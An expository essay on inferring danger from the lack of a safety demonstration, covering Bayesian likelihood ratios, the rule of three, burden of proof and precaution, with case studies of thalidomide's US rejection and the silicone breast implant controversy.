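# Inferring danger from the lack of a demonstration of safety

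## What the argument says and how to weigh it

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or that it is false because nobody has proved it. The name goes back to John Locke, and logic textbooks still list the argument as a fallacy, often using the example that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they do not. A version common in disputes about medicines, foods and new technologies concludes that X is dangerous because nobody has shown that X is safe. It can be called the not-proven-safe argument. Critics have used it against drugs, implants, crops, mobile phones and vaccines, and more recently against advanced artificial intelligence.

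Most of these disputes mix the question of what to believe about a danger when safety hasn't been demonstrated with the question of what to do in the meantime. A person can think a danger improbable and still have good reason to refuse the risk. Much of the confusion around the argument comes from treating a reason for caution as a finding of harm.

### The argument and its mirror image

Tuzet (2015), in *On the Absence of Evidence*, a study of legal argument, compares two arguments about silicone breast implants, which were the subject of a long legal fight in the United States. One is that the implants are safe because there is no scientific proof that they are unsafe, and the other is that they are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. For a new product, both kinds of proof are often missing. If a lack of proof were enough by itself to establish the opposite,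 the product would then be both safe and unsafe.

Both sentences are fallacies if "therefore" means that the conclusion follows deductively, but Tuzet notes that people rarely offer such arguments as deductions. Someone indoors who would hear rain on the roof, and hears none, reasonably concludes that it is not raining. The silence supports that conclusion, though it could be wrong. Likewise, whether a missing proof about implants supports any conclusion depends on background knowledge and on how hard anyone has looked for proof.

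The argument also requires that "safe" and "dangerous" be the only options, because rejecting one description supports another only if no third is available. Andone and Lomelí Hernández (2022), in *On Arguments from Ignorance in Policy-Making*, give the example of a product that nobody has proved unhealthy. This does not show that the product is healthy, since it may have no effect on health, or it may be full of sugar if the testers looked only for toxic ingredients. "Safe" and "dangerous" become the only options once somebody fixes a level of harm, with "dangerous" meaning above that level and "safe" meaning at or below it. Without a stated level, either party can change what counts as dangerous after the evidence comes in.

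### How complete the record is

The modern treatment of the argument begins with *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004). In it, Oaksford and Hahn held that the textbook cases are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. Their examples went from "nobody has seen a toxic effect" to "the drug is not toxic". The ghost argument goes the other way, from "nobody has proved that ghosts do not exist" to "ghosts exist". In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005), Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir asked whether this reversal is the real fallacy. They call an argument of the form "nobody has proved that not-P, so P" the "opposite polarity" case.

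To call a thing safe is to deny that it does harm above the stated level. The not-proven-safe argument therefore infers that X does such harm from the fact that nobody has proved it doesn't. In classical logic, P follows from "it is false that not-P", but not from "nobody has said not-P", since people may have said P or may never have discussed the matter.

Hahn and her co-authors argue that how much follows from a lack of evidence depends on how complete the record is. In their example, someone asks the organiser of a staff picnic whether a colleague named Smith is coming, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he's not. If nobody has answered the invitation yet, this is almost no evidence that Smith is coming. If everybody has answered, he is coming. In between, confidence should rise with the number of people who have replied. The degree to which a record contains everything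 that belongs in it is called epistemic closure. The organiser's inbox is not closed at all on the first morning, while a railway timetable is close to fully closed, so the train does not stop at a station missing from the list.

To see whether people reason in this graded way, Hahn and colleagues gave 72 Cardiff undergraduates short arguments that drew on a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes or a newspaper archive. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave the opposite-polarity form a mean rating of 3.36 (standard error 0.37), well above zero. This is modest evidence, because it concerns what students find convincing about everyday records, not safety, and a rating above zero shows only that they found the arguments at least slightly convincing. The case that people should reason this way rests on the picnic example, where it is hard to deny that the number of replies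 matters.

Hahn and colleagues also reject the popular view that the ghost argument is weak because it illegitimately shifts the burden of proof. They think saying this labels the argument as weak without explaining why. It is weak because few people trust any available test to detect a ghost, and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. Both factors also matter for arguments about safety, and so does the question about the inbox. Of all the things that are safe, what share would have an accepted demonstration of safety by now?

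### Three conclusions from one premise

Someone who objects that nobody has shown X to be safe may be drawing any of three conclusions, each of which needs quite different support.

The boldest conclusion is that X is dangerous. It needs evidence that bears on X: a plausible mechanism of harm, a record of harm from similar things, test results, or the absence of a demonstration that would very probably exist if X were safe.

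Showing that X's safety is unknown is much easier. It requires finding out which studies exist, how large and how good they are, and whether competent people accept them as sufficient. If nobody has done the work and no other knowledge fills the gap, the claim is true whether the chance of danger is one in two or one in a million. Much of the persuasive force of "we simply don't know" comes from listeners taking it to mean that the chance is one in two.

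Another conclusion is that people should treat X as dangerous for now, which is a rule of conduct. Supporting it requires knowing what would happen if people used X and it proved harmful, what they would give up by not using it, and how long it would take to find out whether X is safe. It also requires a judgment about who should produce the evidence.

Tuzet makes a similar distinction in law. Someone may conclude from the absence of evidence against a claim that the claim is true, that it is plausibly true, or that a court should treat it as true. He rejects the first conclusion even by inductive standards, accepts the second where background knowledge supports it, and traces the third to legal presumptions. His main example is the presumption of innocence. He disagrees with writers who describe it as a justified argument from ignorance, in which the court finds no evidence of guilt and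 infers innocence. In his view, an acquittal is a decision to treat the accused as innocent from then on, even if the judge privately believes otherwise. The presumption protects individual liberty and doesn't depend on most defendants being innocent.

Regulators make decisions of the same kind. Toxicologists commonly set a limit for people by taking a dose that proved acceptable in animals and dividing it by 100. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls such figures precautionary defaults, which are assumptions to use until better information arrives, and warns against confusing them with judgments about a substance's properties. A journalist makes this mistake by reporting that a limit or a refused licence proves a substance harmful.

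Andone and Lomelí Hernández apply the same distinction to politicians. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments reasoned that children could go to school because no evidence showed that they could catch the virus. Critics replied that "no evidence" could mean little or poor research. Andone and Lomelí Hernández consider an official's argument from ignorance reasonable only if it concludes that a measure should be taken, not that something is true. There must also be an overriding reason to act before the facts are known, since uncertainty can as easily be a reason to wait.

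### What can count as a demonstration of safety

A safety demonstration is evidence that the relevant experts or authority accept as showing that harm is below a stated level. The evidence they accept varies greatly by field.

The strictest kind of demonstration is a deductive proof. A mathematician can prove that an algorithm, as specified, never returns a negative number, and no testing could overturn the result. But the proof covers only the specification. A proof about a physical object also needs premises about materials, users and surroundings, which rest on observation. Nobody expects such a proof for a drug or a crop.

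Statistics offers an upper bound on harm, meaning the largest risk still compatible with the data at a stated confidence. Suppose that n people independently run the same risk p of some injury, and that none of them suffers it. The chance of so clean a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has sunk to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients and urged it on surgeons who were claiming series of keyhole operations without a death or even a complication. After 300 operations without a given injury, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. More operations without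 the injury lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

An upper bound is easy to misuse. It is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data and is usually well above the best estimate, so the 1% in the surgical example is neither the probability that an operation will go wrong nor the probability that the operation belongs in the "dangerous" class. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on this kind of clean record, warns that using the 95% bound to be conservative may backfire in later predictions or decisions. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior and carrying the full range of uncertainty through to those predictions and decisions.

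The rule of three also assumes that observers would recognise the harm if it occurred, but many harms would go unrecognised. In a talk to a Swedish government conference, *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) imagined three chemicals, with 1,000 people exposed to each. Chemical A gives 0.5% of them a liver cancer that hardly ever occurs otherwise, so doctors can identify the individual victims. B raises the frequency of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, and C raises that of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%. Each chemical makes about five people ill. The five extra cases from C can't be distinguished from ordinary variation, since chance alone would produce 105 or more cases about a third of the time. Hansson counts B as clearly detectable, which is slightly generous for a group of this size (chance would give 15 or more cases about one time in twelve), but the increase would be clear in a somewhat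 larger group.

Hansson's rough rule is that epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is about 10% or more of the background rate. For a common fatal disease with a lifetime risk near 10%, they can therefore miss an added lifetime risk of 1%. The usual proposals for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 or one in a million, and hardly anyone suggests a figure above one in 10,000. The risks that studies can detect are thus two to four orders of magnitude larger than those people regard as minor. Hansson applies this to the reverse argument, concluding that "no known risk" is a poor reason to believe in "no risk". The gap also weakens the not-proven-safe argument, because counting cases cannot show that a substance is safe at a level of one in a million, even if it is harmless.

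Most law requires something looser than proof and broader than a single bound. For example, eCFR's *§ 170.3 Definitions*, part of the continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, defines "safe" for food additives as a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that a substance is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use. The regulation states that complete certainty of absolute harmlessness is impossible in the present state of science. It requires considering probable consumption, the cumulative effect of related substances in the diet, and the safety factors that qualified experts regard as appropriate. General recognition of safety can also be enough.

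How much we can infer from a missing demonstration of safety depends on the standard of proof. If an objector demands complete certainty, nothing passes, not even table salt, so we learn nothing about a new additive from its failure to pass. Under "reasonable certainty", many harmless substances do pass, so one that has gone years without passing begins to look odd.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, turns this into a calculation with three inputs. The prior probability is the probability of danger before taking the missing demonstration into account. The quantity s is the chance that an accepted safety demonstration would exist by now if the thing were safe. The quantity f is the chance that one would exist by now even if the thing were dangerous, because of fraud, bad luck or a test that didn't cover the actual danger.

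Write D for "X is dangerous" and M for "no accepted safety demonstration exists". Bayes' theorem gives

P(D | M) = P(M | D) × P(D) / P(M)

P(not D | M) = P(M | not D) × P(not D) / P(M)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(M) and leaves the odds of danger:

P(D | M) / P(not D | M) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(M | D) / P(M | not D)]

If X is dangerous, a demonstration exists with probability f and is missing with probability 1 − f. If X is safe, it is missing with probability 1 − s. The factor at the end of the line is therefore

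likelihood ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − s)

which is how many times more probable the missing demonstration is if the thing is dangerous than if it is safe. Multiply the prior odds by it and the result is the new odds. In the vocabulary that Hahn and colleagues borrow from medical testing, the missing demonstration is like a positive result on a test for danger, with a sensitivity of 1 − f and a false-positive rate of 1 − s.

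Suppose regulators thoroughly test a certain kind of product, and 100 of 1,000 such products are dangerous, so the prior is 10%. Let s be 0.9 and f be 0.05. Of the 900 safe products, 810 have a demonstration and 90 lack one. Of the 100 dangerous products, 5 have a demonstration and 95 lack one. So 95 of the 185 products without a demonstration are dangerous, and a missing demonstration raises the probability of danger from 10% to 51%. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5.

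If the prior stays at 10% but demonstrations are very hard to produce, with s at 0.05 and f at 0.01, then 855 of the 900 safe products and 99 of the 100 dangerous ones lack a demonstration. The share of dangerous products among those without one is therefore 99 out of 954, or 10.4%. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. An objector can correctly say that nobody has shown the product to be safe, but the lack of a demonstration raises the probability of danger by less than half a percentage point.

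If no demonstration is possible, s and f are both zero and the ratio is exactly 1, so the absence of a demonstration does not change the prior. This contradicts the common intuition that a thing nobody could ever show to be safe must be especially suspect. Sometimes the property that makes a thing hard to test is also evidence of danger. A chemical that stays in the body for decades is hard to test, for example, and its persistence may also make it harmful. In that case, the persistence belongs in the prior. Someone who raises the prior because of persistence and then raises the probability again because no demonstration exists has counted the same fact twice.

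The ratio depends mostly on s. However low f is, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − s), so if half of all safe products would have a demonstration by now, a missing one can at most double the odds of danger. In the thoroughly tested case, setting f to zero only raises the ratio from 9.5 to 10, while lowering s from 0.9 to 0.8 halves it to 4.75 and reduces the final probability from 51% to about 35%. People who disagree about the argument are therefore largely disagreeing about the value of s, even if they never put it that way.

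It is fair to object that nobody measures s and that the prior is often a guess too. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, proves that absent evidence counts against a hypothesis whenever the evidence was more probable if the hypothesis was true than if it was false, but he adds that the proof does not show how much it counts. One can estimate s by checking how many comparable things that turned out safe had an accepted demonstration at the same age. A compound synthesised last month will have an s near zero, while one that has been through ten years of well-funded trials may have a high s. Such estimates are rough, but they are often enough to tell a ratio near 1 from a ratio near 10. Anyone who infers danger from a missing demonstration has already assumed that s is fairly high.

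### Four ways for a demonstration to be missing

"Nobody has shown that it is safe" can describe at least four situations, with very different likelihood ratios.

Often nobody has tried to demonstrate safety. Stephens gives the example of bear tracks around a cabin. Their absence is evidence that no bear came by, provided that somebody looked. A person who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, and so learns nothing. Similarly, if nobody has attempted a safety study, s and f are both zero and the ratio is 1. An exception is when the reason for not trying is itself informative. A manufacturer who suspects a bad result may choose not to run the study, so the lack of one is somewhat more likely for dangerous products than for safe ones.

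Other attempts to demonstrate safety are inconclusive, usually because the study was too small. Suppose that a regulator wants evidence that a treatment injures fewer than one patient in 1,000, and that a company has treated 300 patients without an injury. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the injury rate is 1%, which is ten times too high to meet the standard. Yet the absence of injuries is certain if the treatment is harmless, and has a probability of about 74% if it injures one patient in 1,000. If those are the only two possibilities and the prior probability of danger is 10%, the result lowers it to about 7.6%. The treatment is still "not proven safe", but the only data on it are weak evidence of safety. It therefore matters what an inconclusive study found, as well as that it failed to meet the standard.

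Tuzet argues that when a proper attempt to demonstrate safety has failed, we no longer have a mere absence of evidence. Someone who searches a room thoroughly and does not find Robert has evidence that Robert is not there. Likewise, if a product fails a test that nine out of ten safe products pass, the failure is some evidence that the product is dangerous. Critics should still ask how it failed. If the testers saw injuries, the injuries are the evidence and the argument from ignorance is unnecessary. If the laboratory lost its funding halfway, the attempt was inconclusive.

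In the remaining situation, somebody has the result and withholds it. Tuzet cites the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that when a party could obtain favourable evidence cheaply and does not present it, a court may infer that the party is hiding unfavourable evidence. US employment law works partly on this principle. A qualified applicant who lost a job to someone of another race can win without further proof if the employer offers no reason, since an employer with an innocent reason could easily have given it. For a company that has run a safety study and would almost certainly publish a good result, s might be 0.95 and f 0.05. The ratio is then 19, and a prior of 10% becomes 68%. The inference weakens if the company has other motives for silence, such as trade secrets or a cautious legal department, because these would lead it to withhold good results too.

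### Acting before the danger is known

People sometimes have to decide before they know s and f. Societies handle this partly through the burden of proof, the rule that settles which side must produce evidence and who wins if that side produces none. Tuzet explains that lawyers divide this burden in two. A burden of production requires a party to bring enough evidence for an issue to be considered, and a burden of persuasion requires it to prove a claim to some standard. A regulator might ask critics of a product for credible signs of harm and, if they supply them, ask the maker for evidence of safety. Neither demand is evidence of how probable the harm is.

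The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which authorities may or must take protective action before anyone has proved harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that its best-known statements differ in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration addresses threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, and says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. This usually means proving safety to a set threshold, though critics often take it to mean proving safety with absolute certainty, which would stop everything. A practical argument for this burden is that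 it gives a firm a reason to gather data, whereas "safe until proven otherwise" gives it a reason not to.

Hansson bases this on a difference between two decisions. Scientists deciding what to put in the textbooks demand strong evidence, because a false entry misleads everyone who builds on it. Officials deciding whether to restrict a chemical can reasonably act on weaker evidence, because people may die while they wait for the textbook standard to be met. He remarks that it would be a strange coincidence if the two standards always matched. Some philosophers go further and say decision-makers should give extra weight to evidence of harm when forming their beliefs. Others object that discounting evidence on one side only will distort beliefs over time and do more harm than good. Hansson's version avoids this problem because the cautious official reads the evidence exactly as the scientist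 does but acts sooner.

It is harder to say how much sooner to take precautions. Maximin, a very cautious rule, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad and ignores probabilities. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first, even if the outcome of 5 is very improbable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Nassim Taleb and colleagues reserve strong precaution for the risk of global ruin.

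Even so, it is not always clear which option is more cautious. The encyclopedia retells Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might do nothing, and will in any case harm the animals that drink there. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst case is −17 with the iron and −12 without it. The better choice under maximin is therefore to leave the lake alone, but under another respectable rule, which minimises the largest regret in hindsight, it is to add the iron. Nobody has shown that either option is safe, so the not-proven-safe argument applies to both and gives no reason to prefer one.

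Where people can put even a rough probability on the danger, a simple threshold does better. Let B be the benefit of going ahead if the thing is safe, L the loss if it is dangerous, and p the probability of danger, and let refusal count as zero. Going ahead is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average. This is positive only if

p < B / (B + L)

Doctors have long reasoned this way about treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. It recommends withholding treatment below the lower one, testing between the two, and treating without testing above the higher one. Testing is also worth considering in arguments about safety, where the choice is seldom only between yes and no.

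The formula adds benefits and losses together regardless of who receives them, a practice Hansson objects to in risk analysis. In the formula, a factory's profits may outweigh its neighbours' illness, but the neighbours have a claim not to bear the risk unless someone can justify exposing them to it. The threshold also falls to zero as L grows without limit, so anyone allowed to call a loss infinite can forbid anything. The size of L therefore needs evidence as much as p does.

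If the possible loss equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%. The missing demonstration moves the well-tested product from 10% to 51%, which is enough to change the decision. The hard-to-test product rises only to 10.4%, so going ahead is reasonable. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the threshold drops to 1%, and refusing the hard-to-test product is also right, as it already was at 10%, before anyone pointed out that a demonstration was missing.

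## Thalidomide and silicone breast implants

The lack of a safety demonstration is most informative when safe products usually get one. Inferring danger from that lack should therefore be most justified when a company has a legal duty to show safety, money for studies and established methods for running them. The makers of thalidomide, a sleeping pill, and of silicone breast implants were roughly in that position. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept both products off the open market because their makers had not shown them to be safe. Thalidomide proved to be one of the most harmful drugs ever sold. The implants are harder to judge. Studies did not confirm the illness most people feared, but doctors later found a cancer that hardly anyone had been looking for.

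### Frances Kelsey's objections

Thalidomide went on sale in Europe in about 1957, and in September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had started work there on 1 August. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave it to a newcomer because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

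The FDA then had 60 days to object to a drug application, after which approval was automatic. Reviewers who objected had to describe specific gaps, and Kelsey and two colleagues found many. The chemist caught errors in Merrell's translations from German. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorb thalidomide poorly, so their survival of huge doses was less reassuring than it looked. Kelsey judged the human studies. She had about 30 doctors' reports, many closer to testimonials than to research. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, noticed a claim that the drug had no lethal dose and, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, remarked that the same could be said of no other substance. Kelsey asked Merrell for better evidence. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) notes that she did not necessarily think the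 drug was unsafe at this point, only unproven.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for a long time. Some cases were severe and possibly irreversible. She asked Merrell to question the American doctors who had given patients the drug for long periods, and several more cases emerged. Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, went to Europe and on his return suggested that poor diet might be the cause. Kelsey was not impressed. In May she wrote to him that the company had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not been open about it.

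The nerve damage led her to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that some drugs affect foetuses and newborns far more than adults. The antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies, whose livers could not break it down, and hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some baby girls. Thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves within a few months, and nobody knew what up to nine months of it would do to a foetus. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy, when it was given to make the mother more comfortable. The company was unwilling to do a longer study but offered to print a warning on the label.

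In September 1961 Merrell brought its investigators to a conference to support the application. Kelsey recalled that they stopped criticising the FDA when the question of safety in pregnancy came up and they realised there were no data. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reproduces her memo of 26 September, in which she still raised the possible effect on a foetus and Murray pressed for a deadline that would get the pills on sale by Christmas.

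The German manufacturer took thalidomide off the market on 27 November 1961, after doctors linked it to a wave of severe birth defects, especially missing or shortened limbs. Murray told the FDA three days later, and Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. By then the drug had harmed thousands of children worldwide. Merrell had also given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for trials, and told some of them not to bother much with records. The FDA attributed ten American cases of limb defects to these supplies and at least seven to pills obtained abroad.

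### Evidence of danger, or a reason to wait

Kelsey admitted that the news from Germany surprised her. She described her objections to thalidomide as theoretical and "largely based on the fact that there was no evidence that it was safe". She had concluded that the FDA should wait, which is a weaker claim than saying that the drug was dangerous.

Whether the missing evidence pointed to the danger is a separate question for the drug's general safety and for its safety in pregnancy. Companies routinely produced enough evidence of general safety to get a sedative approved, so Merrell's failure to do so was somewhat informative. But Kelsey suspected an innocent reason for the poor application, that Merrell had expected easy approval because the drug had sold well in Europe. Drug companies seldom studied safety in pregnancy in 1960, so most harmless sedatives would also have lacked a demonstration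 of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one sedative in 20 harms the foetus. If only 5% of the harmless ones and 1% of the harmful ones would have an accepted pregnancy study, a missing study raises the probability of harm from 5% to about 5.2%. But by September 1961 Kelsey had been asking for evidence for months, and she would have welcomed simple case histories of women who had used the drug throughout pregnancy. Merrell had strong reason to collect them, since it could draw on the European market and stood to lose the Christmas sales season. If half of the harmless drugs and a tenth of the harmful ones would have had acceptable evidence by then, its absence raises the probability of harm to about 8.7%. In this example, Merrell's continued failure to provide evidence was a stronger sign of harm than the original gap, but harm was still improbable.

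The nerve damage was stronger evidence than the missing studies. It was a known injury in adults, which made an injury to the foetus more plausible. Kelsey's suspicion rested partly on this direct evidence about the drug, as well as on the missing studies.

Refusing to approve thalidomide could be justified even if the drug was probably safe. Other sleeping pills were available, so one more added little benefit, while an injury to a child could last a lifetime. If the possible loss was 99 times the benefit, for example, even a 2% chance of harm was too high. Merrell argued that thalidomide was much harder to commit suicide with than the barbiturates then in use. Kelsey thought there was some truth in this but that it did not outweigh the unknowns about the drug.

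The study in late pregnancy shows that the quality of a demonstration matters as much as its existence. Thalidomide damages limbs in the early weeks, so a trial in the last months would have gone well no matter how much limb damage the drug caused early on. If the FDA had accepted the trial as a demonstration of safety, thalidomide would have passed. A test that misses the period of danger has a high f, the chance that a demonstration of safety is accepted for a dangerous product.

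Murray reversed the not-proven-safe argument, inferring safety from the lack of demonstrated harm. He reasoned that so many people had taken thalidomide that someone would have noticed by now if it caused problems in pregnancy. Doctors in Europe had noticed an increase in the defects but had not yet connected it with the drug. A German investigator named Weicker made a related mistake. He wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen similar defects, and only one, in Cincinnati, reported some. He believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so he took the lack of cases elsewhere as evidence that the drug was not the cause. But Americans had hardly been exposed to it, and Cincinnati was Merrell's home city.

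### The implant restriction of 1992

Silicone breast implants reached patients in the 1960s, before US law required makers of such devices to show they were safe. A 1976 law gave the FDA power to demand evidence, but the agency dealt with other devices first and did not require safety data on silicone-gel implants until 1991. By then about a million American women had implants, and some of them had developed connective-tissue diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and lupus, in which the immune system attacks the joints, skin or other organs.

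The FDA found the makers' data inadequate. On 16 April 1992 its commissioner, David Kessler, restricted silicone-gel implants to clinical studies. Women with a medical need, such as reconstruction after breast cancer, could still enter a study, but few places were open to women who wanted larger breasts. Kessler argued that the law required makers to demonstrate safety and did not require the FDA to demonstrate harm. He did not claim to have shown that the implants caused disease.

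Many people still took the decision as a warning. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported a public clash over it involving the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose executive editor, Marcia Angell, wrote that the decision had caused "great fears" among the women who already had implants. A woman considering implants could avoid an unknown risk by waiting, but women who already had them could avoid it only by having surgery to remove them, which carries risks of its own.

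Lawsuits had already begun. In one trial, lawyers accused the manufacturer Dow Corning of having known for years that implants were dangerous and of hiding it. Their evidence was a set of internal documents, which the FDA also considered in its deliberations. Angell later wrote, in an account published by the Manhattan Institute, that these papers contained no evidence that implants were harmful. In her view, they revealed a company more eager to start selling a softer implant in the 1970s than to make sure of its safety. That is a serious charge, but it is better evidence that Dow Corning failed to find out whether implants were dangerous than that it knew they were. In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a settlement of about $4.25 billion, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy the following year, before most of the large studies had been published.

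Cases of illness alone could not show whether implants were the cause. If one woman in 100 develops a connective-tissue disease, about 10,000 of a million women with implants will have one by coincidence. Many of them will have fallen ill after the operation, and to them the implants will look like the cause. Researchers had to find out whether women with implants fell ill more often than similar women without them.

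### What the studies found

*Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases and Other Disorders after Breast Implantation* (Gabriel et al., 1994) compared 749 women in one Minnesota county who had received implants with 1,498 women of similar age who had not. Five women with implants and ten without developed a connective-tissue disease, the same proportion of each group. The relative risk (the rate among women with implants divided by the rate among the others) was 1.06, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.97, so the study could not exclude a near tripling of the risk.

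A larger study, *Silicone Breast Implants and the Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases and Symptoms* (Sánchez-Guerrero et al., 1995), used data on 87,501 nurses whom Harvard researchers had been following since 1976 for other purposes. It stopped counting cases in May 1990, before the publicity could influence who reported an illness. It confirmed 516 cases of connective-tissue disease, including three among the 1,183 nurses with implants. The relative risk was 0.6, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.0. The FDA told patients that such studies offered reassurance that women with implants were not at a "greatly increased" risk. This study could not support a stronger reassurance, because its confidence interval included a doubling of the risk.

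One very large study did find an increase in connective-tissue disease. Hennekens and colleagues (1996), in *Self-reported Breast Implants and Connective-Tissue Diseases in Female Health Professionals*, sent questionnaires to 395,543 women, of whom 10,830 reported having implants. These women reported connective-tissue disease 24% more often than the others (confidence interval 8% to 41%). Chance was an unlikely explanation in a study this large. But the women answered between 1992 and 1995, at the height of the controversy, and the researchers had not checked the diagnoses against medical records. Women with implants may have been more willing to report an uncertain diagnosis, and a larger sample does not reduce that bias.

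At Congress's request, the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the US government, reviewed the whole literature in *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999). Its committee found no convincing evidence that implants caused connective-tissue disease. It considered the main safety problem to be local complications, including ruptures, painful hardening of the scar tissue around the implant, and the further operations these required. A year later, Janowsky, Kupper and Hulka's *Meta-Analyses of the Relation between Silicone Breast Implants and the Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases* put the combined relative risk at 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.04, a far tighter limit than any of the early studies had provided.

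These results did not answer every question Kessler had asked in 1992. Medtech Insight's *Silicone breast implants* reports that when two research groups presented findings of no association at a rheumatology meeting, he welcomed the studies but said much more work was needed, and asked how many years the devices lasted before they ruptured. Evidence that implants do not cause lupus does not show how long they last, so the FDA could accept the new findings and still withhold approval.

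The makers were slow to supply the rest. *Breast Implants*, by the National Center for Health Research, an organisation critical of the industry, gives follow-up figures from the studies through which women could still get implants. After three years, two manufacturers, Inamed and Mentor, had kept track of 27% and 19% of their reconstruction patients, respectively. Researchers can infer almost nothing from studies that lose this many patients. If 5% of the patients who remained in the Inamed study had a certain problem, the rate among all its patients could be anywhere from about 1% to 74%, depending on what happened to the women who dropped out. In January 2004 the FDA declined to approve Inamed's implants.

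The FDA approved both companies' silicone-gel implants in November 2006, based on studies that had followed patients for two or three years. According to *The FDA & Breast Implants*, a history on an advocacy website, it also required each company to follow more than 40,000 women for ten years. The FDA thus acknowledged that the implants' long-term safety was still an open question.

In January 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system that can develop in the fluid and scar tissue around an implant. Later evidence linked the cancer mainly to implants with a textured surface, whether they contained silicone gel or salt water. By July 2019, when the FDA asked the manufacturer Allergan to recall its most textured implants, it knew of 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide. At the time, estimates of the lifetime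 risk with textured implants ranged from about one in 30,000 to one in 3,800.

The earlier studies had almost no chance of finding this lymphoma. Even if all 1,183 nurses with implants had textured ones and the highest of those estimates were right, one would expect about a third of a case among them. Doctors detected the lymphoma because it hardly ever occurs in the breast without an implant, so a few dozen cases stood out. The implants resemble Hansson's imaginary chemical that causes a very rare liver cancer.

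The lymphoma only partly vindicates the 1992 critics of implants. Their main prediction concerned a different disease and failed when tested. The restriction applied to the silicone filling, while textured implants filled with salt water stayed on sale. Whether the lymphoma makes implants "dangerous" also depends on the stated level of harm, since a risk of one in 3,800 is below a limit of one in 1,000 but well above a limit of one in 100,000.

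### Why silence can be evidence

The jurors who suspected Dow Corning of hiding something were reasoning in a sensible way, and economists have worked out the conditions under which such reasoning holds. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, independently showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may be unable to profit from silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument, because sellers lose the protection of silence one at a time.

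Suppose five firms each make a child's car seat. If buyers knew how safe each seat was, they would pay $100 for the safest, $80, $60 and $40 for the next three, and $20 for the worst. Each firm knows how safe its own seat is and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent but cannot lie. If every firm is silent, buyers cannot tell the seats apart, so they pay the average, $60.

The maker of the safest seat will not accept this, since proof would bring it $100. Once it discloses, buyers know that the remaining seats are worth $50 on average. The maker of the $80 seat therefore discloses too, and the average falls to $40. The third seat is worth more than this, so its maker discloses, and the average falls to $30. The maker of the $40 seat then does the same. Buyers can now take silence as proof of the worst quality, even though no firm has admitted anything, and they will pay no more than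 $20 for the last seat.

To apply the likelihood ratio, let "dangerous" mean the worst seat, so the prior probability of danger is 20%. Every safe seat gets a demonstration and the dangerous one does not, so s = 1 and f = 0. If a firm gives no demonstration, the probability that its seat is dangerous rises from 20% to 100%.

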